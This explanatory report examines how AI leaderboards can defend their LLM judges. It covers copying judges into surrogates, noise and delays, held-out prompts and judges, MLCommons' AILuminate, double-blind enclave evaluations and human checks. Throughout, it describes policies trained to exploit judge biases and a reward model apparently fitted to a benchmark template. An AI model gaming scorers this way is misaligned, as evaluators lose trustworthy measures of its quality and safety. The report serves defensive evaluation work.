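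None of these disputes involved a leaderboard's terms, and the 2025 translation contest had no rule against training on its metrics. Terms of service also have little force over a scorer with open weights. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, counts distillation as authorised if an open model's licence permits it (*Adversarial Distillation*, 2026). OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under a permissive licence, so a developer would not need to ask permission to copy it the way Liu, Yu and colleagues did.

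A leaderboard's rules could instead ban entrants from training against its scorer or any copy of it. The organiser could then disqualify an entry, but proving a breach would usually require training records that only the developer has. A ban could also make developers more secretive. The organisers could connect Shy-hunyuan-MT's results to its training because the translation teams described their training rewards in public. Requiring entrants to name the scorers they trained against would preserve that information, but would depend on their honesty.

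### Scores without explanations

An operator can keep a judge's written reasoning private, and the surrogate experiments described earlier give some support for doing so.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief describes a related risk, which it calls "autograding". A user asks a powerful model to grade an answer and then explain its whole method, including its criteria and how it finds and weighs errors. The forum worries that a rival could use these explanations to train a model that reasons equally well. For a leaderboard, the same explanations would also show a developer what the judge rewards. The brief notes that all the methods it describes have legitimate uses, which makes misuse hard to detect.

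A leaderboard's organiser can withhold explanations more easily than a chatbot provider can, because the organiser writes the judge's instructions and can release only the score. Chatbot users expect to be able to ask for reasons. Anthropic now gives users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, but reports that some companies still extracted the original.

Even a bare number can reveal part of the explanation if the rubric is public. Take the rubric with weights of 5, 3 and 2 from the example about two medicines. An answer can meet eight different combinations of these criteria, and six of them produce a unique score. A score of 0.8, for example, means that the answer missed only the criterion with a weight of 2. Only a score of 0.5 is ambiguous, because it could come from the first criterion alone or from the other two together. Giving all three criteria equal weight would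 hide more, since a score of 0.67 would show that the answer missed one criterion but not which one.

Hiding the judge's explanations also deprives honest developers of useful information. If a model's average falls from 7.2 to 6.8, its developer can't tell whether the answers got worse or the judge misread them. Outsiders also have a harder time finding the judge's faults. For example, they could not have learned from the scores alone why gpt-oss-120b overrated refusals. An operator could reduce these problems by showing explanations to auditors who don't submit models.

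### Coarse, noisy and delayed scores

An operator can also return less precise scores, but only drastic rounding makes much difference. Liu, Yu and colleagues used a gold-standard judge that gave only whole numbers from 0 to 9, and their surrogates still learned to match it closely.

Another option is to add random noise. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) studies this for models that choose between fixed options, such as the answers to a multiple-choice question. These models are easier to copy if they return a number for every option rather than only their choice. Caliber adds noise to those numbers and calculates how much noise will lower a given model's accuracy to a chosen level. When each model was calibrated separately, its accuracy came within about 1% of that level on average. Copies trained on the noisy numbers generally became correspondingly worse. Caliber was not tested on reward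 models or LLM judges that grade written answers.

Suppose an operator adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points to scores on a ten-point scale. A developer can reduce this to half a point for one answer by averaging 16 scores, because the standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of queries. The operator can prevent this by always adding the same noise to the same answer, so that repeated queries return the same number. However, Wang and colleagues caution that their guarantee applies only to recovering the original numbers for a single input. A surrogate learns from many different inputs and can average out some of the noise across them.

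GRPO can also average out noise added to the scores, but it needs more scores to do so. If the scores in a group would normally have a standard deviation of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 2 raises their variance from 1 to 5, so the developer needs roughly five times as many scores for an equally accurate update. For an honest user averaging over 1,000 prompts, the noise adds an error of only about 0.06 points. It is a much bigger problem for someone checking a single answer.

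Wang and colleagues propose adding noise only for accounts that a detector has flagged. This gives the operator an option between full access and a ban, and makes false alarms less harmful. The US agencies similarly advise AI companies to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, and Help Net Security reports that this can include secretly sending suspects to weaker models. Secret changes are harder to justify for a scorer. A chatbot's answer may still be useful in a different style, but a scorer returns only a number, and an honest researcher who was wrongly flagged could publish false results. If the operator adds the same amount of noise for everyone and says so, users can account for it.

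Extra accounts don't get round a delay. GRPO needs the scores from one batch before it can update the policy and generate the next. If the scorer returned results once a day, the 1,200 steps in Liu, Yu and colleagues' longest runs would take 3.3 years, however many accounts the developer had. The developer could take fewer steps with larger batches, but the policy would then write each batch without the many updates that an ordinary run would have made along the way. The delay would add only a day for DPO or a surrogate, which can use scores collected all at once. Honest users would also wait a day, which matters little for a published ranking but a good deal to someone testing small changes to a model.

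### Tests that only the evaluator runs

Under the strictest controls, outsiders cannot submit their own answers for scoring. A developer submits a model, and the organiser runs it, scores its answers and publishes the total, as MLCommons does with the private evaluator behind AILuminate. Developers can still learn only from the totals of repeated submissions, so organisers also cap the number of submissions.

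The evaluator has to pay to run every model, and developers have to trust it with access to models they may not have released. Small teams can't check their work before entering, while a large company can afford to build its own judge and practise on that.

Closing the scorer also keeps out people who might find its faults. Landesberg could measure how badly GPT-5 chose between answers to the same prompt because GPT-5 was available to query. If a private scorer has a similar weakness, its operator may be the only one able to notice it, and may have little reason to publicise it. A policy trained on a similar judge could still exploit the weakness, as happened with GPT-4.1.

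## Held-out prompts and held-out judges

Limits on access can slow a developer down, but they can't show whether a model got its rank by giving better answers or by training on the test. An organiser can check this with *held-out prompts*, which are test prompts that developers never see, or with a *held-out judge*, which is a second scorer or a panel of people that developers can't query.

### What each one catches

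Suppose a model's score on a leaderboard rises from 60 to 72 after training. Of the 12 added points, 3 come from better answers, 4 from practice on the public prompts, and 5 from habits the judge overrates, such as writing at length. Suppose also that the leaderboard's judge and a held-out judge use the same scale and share no weaknesses, and that the three gains are additive. The table shows the model's score from each judge on the public prompts and on held-out prompts.

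| | Leaderboard's judge | Held-out judge |
|---|---|---|
| Public prompts | 72 (all three gains) | 67 (better answers and practice) |
| New prompts | 68 (better answers and the judge's biases) | 63 (better answers only) |

An organiser who changed only the prompts would see a score of 68 and conclude that eight of the 12 points were real, when only three were. The other five come from the judge's biases, and they remain because the habits that produced them carry over to new prompts, as seems to have happened with the unseen texts in the 2025 translation contest.

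A held-out LLM judge usually removes only part of the false gain, because judges can share weaknesses, as the GPT-4.1 results on Arena-Hard-V2 showed.

### How AILuminate works

MLCommons' safety benchmark, AILuminate, holds back both prompts and a judge, although it protects the prompts more fully. Version 1.0, described in *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), sends a chatbot prompts that seek harmful or undesirable answers in 12 categories, including violent crime, hate and defamation. The score is the percentage of answers that violate a published standard, so a lower score is better.

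Three contractors supplied the prompts in roughly equal numbers. MLCommons drew a practice set and an official set at random from the same pool, each with 12,000 prompts per language and 1,000 per category. Developers can get the practice set, a tenth of which is freely available online. The official set determines the published grades and stays secret. MLCommons also has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set or use to look for overfitting.

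An ensemble of language models decides whether each answer violates the standard. MLCommons made some of them for this benchmark by fine-tuning open *guard models*, which are safety classifiers that developers use to screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs. The others are general models with written instructions. The fine-tuning data came from several chatbots' answers to practice prompts. Three people labelled each answer, and the majority decided. People also check a small share of the ensemble's verdicts.

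MLCommons keeps the ensemble's exact models, training data and rule for combining verdicts secret so that nobody can use the ensemble to filter a chatbot's answers. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers violate the standard and the ensemble flags 80% of those. A developer who had the ensemble could block every answer it flagged, and the measured violation rate would fall to zero even though about 1% of the answers would still violate the standard.

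A chatbot's grade depends on how its violation rate compares with that of a reference model, the worse-scoring of the two safest openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A rate between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's earns "Good". A lower rate earns "Very Good", and a higher one earns "Fair", or "Poor" if it is at least three times the reference's. For example, if the reference violates the standard in 4% of its answers and a chatbot in 3%, the ratio is 0.75 and the grade is "Good". "Excellent" requires a rate of 0.1% or less, regardless of the reference's rate.

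Developers can prepare with three unofficial tests, which MLCommons' *Technical Users* sets out alongside the official one:

| Test | Prompts | Evaluator | Publishable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Open guard model | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Open guard model | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' private ensemble | No |
| Official | 12,000, secret | MLCommons' private ensemble | Yes |

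The official test returns only a grade report, not results for individual items, but according to the MLCommons FAQ, developers can see how the practice tests classify individual prompts. If that includes the online version, a single run gives a developer 12,000 verdicts from the private ensemble on its own model's answers. That is several times what the small surrogates in *JudgeStealer* needed, and 14 runs would supply as many labels as Liu, Yu and colleagues used. Neither the FAQ nor the technical page mentions a limit on practice runs. However, AILuminate's verdicts are only pass or fail, and there is no evidence that anyone has used them this way.

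MLCommons also restricts how developers use their results. Under its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, nobody may publish an unofficial result, but companies can share practice results internally if they label them as unofficial. When they advertise an official grade, they must name the system, the language and the benchmark version, and they can compare it only with grades from the same version and language. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the advertised system must also match the tested one, and developers must not tune a model to selectively refuse the benchmark's topics. MLCommons can correct the public record or permanently ban a system that breaks the rules.

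These rules stop developers from advertising practice scores, which could come from prompts they had trained on. They also stop outsiders from publishing comparisons of practice and official scores. MLCommons balanced the two sets so that a system should score similarly on both, and it asks developers to contact it if their grades differ significantly. But its descriptions of the benchmark include no figures for any such gap, so readers can't tell whether developers have overfitted to the practice prompts.

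AILuminate version 1.1 added French in February 2025, as insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reported. In June 2026, the benchmark's main page still listed AILuminate as Safety v1.0. By then, MLCommons had results for English and French and had added a draft test (version 0.5) of resistance to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

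Keeping prompts secret can't fix a weakness in the scoring rule. AILuminate doesn't measure whether answers are useful, so a chatbot that refused every request would earn "Excellent" on the practice, official and reserve prompts alike. MLCommons acknowledges that this is possible but expects such systems to be rare.

### Testing for a gap

Suppose a judge passes 78% of a model's answers to 1,000 public prompts and 71% of its answers to 1,000 hidden ones. The standard error of the difference is

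√(0.78 × 0.22 / 1,000 + 0.71 × 0.29 / 1,000) = 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points. The seven-point gap is 3.6 times as large. If the model's true pass rate were the same on both kinds of prompt, a gap of at least seven points in either direction would occur about once in 3,000 tests.

With only 100 prompts in each set, the standard error would be 6.1 points and the same gap would be unremarkable. A very large gap can be detected with fewer questions. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, cites a 2023 report that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten older programming problems from the website Codeforces and none out of ten recent ones. If the problems' age made no difference, the chance that all ten successes would fall among the older ones would be one in 184,756.

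Once luck is ruled out, the most important alternative to training on the public prompts is that the hidden prompts are harder. Drawing both sets at random from one pool, as MLCommons did, largely prevents this. If the hidden set was written later or by different people, the organiser can test a model that was finished before the public prompts appeared. If this older model has a similar pass rate and scores five points lower on the hidden prompts than on the public ones, only two of the seven points are specific to the suspect model. Assuming the two models' errors are independent, this excess has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so it could easily be luck.

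Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models with "Good" or "Very Good" grades on AILuminate did worse when tested with jailbreaks. Safety fell for every model tested, and the jailbreaks were deliberate attacks, harder than the ordinary prompts, so the drop isn't evidence that anyone had trained on the ordinary ones.

Several other explanations are possible:

- Some prompts may be variants of one another. If the 1,000 prompts in each set were five near-copies of each of 200 ideas, the standard error could be as high as 4.3 points, and a seven-point gap would be much less surprising.
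- The developer may have picked this version because it did well on the public prompts. Choosing the best of 25 equally good versions would add about 2.6 points by luck alone.
- The judge may be more accurate on one set. AILuminate's ensemble learned from answers to practice prompts, so its error rate could be different on the official ones.
- The two runs may have used different settings, instructions or versions of the model.

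In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) avoided the difficulty problem by altering public questions instead of writing new ones. Wang tested reward models on JudgeBench, a public benchmark that checks whether a scorer prefers correct answers to wrong ones. Its 154 knowledge questions ended with an instruction to write the letter of the chosen answer five times. Wang removed the instruction and the repeated letters, a change that shouldn't affect which answer is correct.

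Four reward models from the company Skywork lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points of accuracy, while Skywork's flagship lost 13.6, falling from 80.5% to 66.9%. The flagship's larger drop suggests that it had learned the benchmark's template, but the extra loss of about eight points comes from only 12 or 13 questions. Zhilin Wang also treats the result as suggestive, not proof.

Even an otherwise unexplained gap between public and held-out scores doesn't show intent, because developers can collect public prompts by accident when they gather training data from the web. The absence of a gap doesn't rule out training against the judge either, because a policy fitted only to the judge's biases could score 78% on both sets.

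### Private content, public design

Truong and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, argue that benchmarks should hide their content and publish their design. *Content* includes the questions, the answer key, the rule for marking answers and the formula for the total. *Design* is the quality the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that its scores measure it.

Truong and colleagues base part of their argument on economic models of incentives. In one, an organiser announces two possible ways of weighting the results and chooses between them at random. Suppose a leaderboard measures accuracy and clarity. If everyone knows that accuracy counts for 80%, developers will work mainly on accuracy. If a coin toss decides whether it counts for 80% or 20%, a cautious developer will work on both. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that such results depend on the economic model's assumptions,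 and that openness can be better when developers respond by making real improvements.

They then compare existing tests, including these four:

| Test | What stays private | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, a US college admissions test | Current questions | Specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades |
| Face Recognition Vendor Test, run by the US standards institute NIST | Test data, often even after the evaluation | Protocols, results and error analyses |
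| SEAL, run by the company Scale AI | Test sets and scoring thresholds | General methods and broad task categories |
| HELM, run by Stanford University | Almost nothing | Prompts, answers, scores and scoring code |

HELM lets anyone check its results, but developers can also train on its prompts. SEAL protects its prompts well and even excludes models that may already have received them through an API. But outsiders can't repeat SEAL's evaluation, judge whether the questions are fair or confirm that no entrant had seen them, so they have to take its scores on trust.

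This objection is stronger when the organiser has a commercial interest. Scale AI, which runs SEAL, also supplies training data to AI developers, so a client's training data could resemble SEAL's tests even if nobody leaked a question. Supporters of full openness also argue that secrecy gives an advantage to whoever has privileged access, and they would rather deal with contamination by constantly adding new questions.

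NIST avoids most of the conflict of interest because it is a government body with no product to sell. Its scoring is also easier because it knows whose face is in each picture, so it can check matches on hidden data against the true identities. A leaderboard with an LLM judge has no answer key, and hiding its prompts doesn't correct the judge's errors. The NIST precedent therefore supports hiding prompts better than it supports trusting a hidden judge.

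Truong and colleagues are also inconsistent about scoring. They define the marking rule as content, which should be private, but later list scoring criteria among the parts of the design that should be public. Either choice is a problem with an LLM judge, because readers need the grading instructions to understand a score, but developers can use them to optimise for it. AILuminate compromises by publishing the standard for a violation and hiding the models that apply it. An organiser could also publish how often its hidden judge agrees with people, broken down by topic and type of model. That would show readers where the judge is unreliable without giving developers verdicts to train on.

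### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

Prompts are hard to keep secret from the developer of a proprietary model, because each query sends a prompt to the developer's servers. MLCommons tests models through an API or a hosting service and has to ask the recipients not to record the prompts or train on them. A developer could avoid this by giving the evaluator the model's weights, but few will hand over something so valuable. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing arrangements gave both sides too little protection, especially evaluators.

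In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test of a technical solution. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes evaluations of a Gemini Flash Lite model in which Google couldn't see the prompts and the evaluators couldn't see the weights. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

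The method relies on a *secure enclave*, a protected computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so that even the company hosting it can't read the data. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the process:

1. One side starts an enclave on a cloud service.
2. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and both sides check that it is what they expect.
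3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the prompts, both encrypted.
4. Each side reviews and approves the other's code, parts of which can stay hidden if they use only permitted operations.
5. The enclave runs the model on the prompts and releases the results to whoever the two sides have agreed should receive them.

Google couldn't see the model's answers either, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit whose software coordinated the exchange. In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only a public model and public data.

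The pilot still required some trust in Google. Its engineers couldn't rewrite all of the model's proprietary code for inspection, so AVERI accepted code it couldn't fully check. Google's own services also signed and verified the enclave's fingerprint. Trask and colleagues say that the method adds less than 5% to the computing required and that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacles. They don't report how safe the model's answers were.

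A secure enclave can protect the prompts but can't correct a flawed judge. If a policy has already learned to write answers that LLM judges overrate, it will write them inside the enclave too. The software would then produce an inflated score, along with cryptographic evidence that it had followed the agreed procedure. AVERI had its staff evaluate the answers instead of relying on an LLM judge, but that decision was separate from using an enclave. The enclave does make the judge harder to copy, because a developer who sees neither the answers nor the individual verdicts can't use them to train a surrogate.

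### Rotation and retirement

Hidden prompts eventually stop being useful, because every evaluation risks exposing them and published total scores reveal a little about them. Truong and colleagues recommend replacing hidden prompts regularly, generating new ones, or limiting how often any model is tested on them.

Replacing prompts makes scores from different periods harder to compare. Suppose harder prompts double every model's violation rate. A chatbot that went from 3% to 6% would seem less safe even though it hadn't changed. AILuminate's relative grades wouldn't change if MLCommons also retested the reference, because the reference would go from 4% to 8% and the ratio of the chatbot's rate to the reference's would still be 0.75. Other leaderboards can retest a few older models on the new prompts to help compare scores across periods.

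An organiser can also replace the prompts gradually and test for a gap between old and new prompts at each change. If 250 of 1,000 prompts are new and a model scores 78% on the old ones and 71% on the new ones, the gap is 7 points with a standard error of 3.2 points. This is weaker evidence than a test with 1,000 prompts on each side, but it requires only a single evaluation.

Once prompts are out of use, the organiser can publish them with the models' answers so outsiders can check whether the test was fair. This answers part of the objection about trust, but only after the scores have had their effect. Publishing the judge's verdicts is riskier if the judge is still in use, because developers could train a surrogate judge on them. Outdated scores can mislead buyers, so MLCommons requires developers to label results from retired versions as obsolete.

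A leaderboard can retire its judge as well, so that habits that raised scores only with the old judge no longer help. If the organiser has kept the models' answers, it can rescore them without running the models again. Rescoring 1,000 answers from each of 50 models takes 50,000 judgments, which would cost $50 at a tenth of a cent each. A second LLM judge is therefore cheap enough to use in every round, but it may share the first judge's weaknesses.

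### The price of regular human checks

Human raters are the most independent check on an LLM judge, but they cost far more. A rater who is paid $30 an hour and takes three minutes to compare two answers costs $1.50 per comparison.

| Human check | Comparisons | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 models, 100 prompts, one rater, twice a year | 2,000 | $3,000 |
| Top 10 models, 1,000 prompts, one rater, twice a year | 20,000 | $30,000 |
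| 50 models, 1,000 prompts, three raters, four times a year | 600,000 | $900,000 |

With 100 comparisons per model, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, so a check of that size can find only large errors in the ranking. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to 1.6 points.

The organiser can compare human verdicts with the LLM judge's on the same answers. Suppose a model beats a fixed rival on 60% of 1,000 prompts according to the judge but on 52% according to people. If the two disagree on 300 prompts, and the judge prefers the model on 190 of these while people prefer it on the other 110, the eight-point gap has a standard error of 1.7 points. The judge might overrate the same style in any model, so the gap doesn't prove that the developer trained on the judge. Whatever the cause, the judge's score is too high, and the organiser can use the human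 result instead.

Reading a sample of answers takes even less work. Training tends to make a successful trick common, so a small sample can reveal it. If a model uses a trick in 30% of its answers, a random sample of 20 will include at least one example 99.9% of the time. Liu, Yu and colleagues discovered their policy's invented rules by reading 100 answers. A modest preference for long or confident answers is harder to notice this way, because no single answer looks wrong.

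Small checks also often miss rare failures, which matter most on a safety benchmark. If 0.5% of a chatbot's answers are violations that the judge misses, a sample of 200 answers has a 37% chance of containing none of them. A rate of 0.5% is five times the limit for AILuminate's top grade. Ghosh and colleagues found that evaluator errors were the largest source of uncertainty in AILuminate's scores. MLCommons says the evaluator's error rates on the draft jailbreak test are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

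Some topics need expert raters. MLCommons asked psychiatric specialists at Stanford to assess answers about suicide and self-harm because an average rater might miss unacceptable ones. At $200 an hour, 1,000 three-minute judgments would cost $10,000 for each model.

A human panel also has to stay held out. If the organiser publishes thousands of its individual verdicts, developers can train a reward model on them and optimise for that panel's tastes. An organiser who wants to use similar raters again should publish the panel's overall rankings and show the individual verdicts only to auditors.
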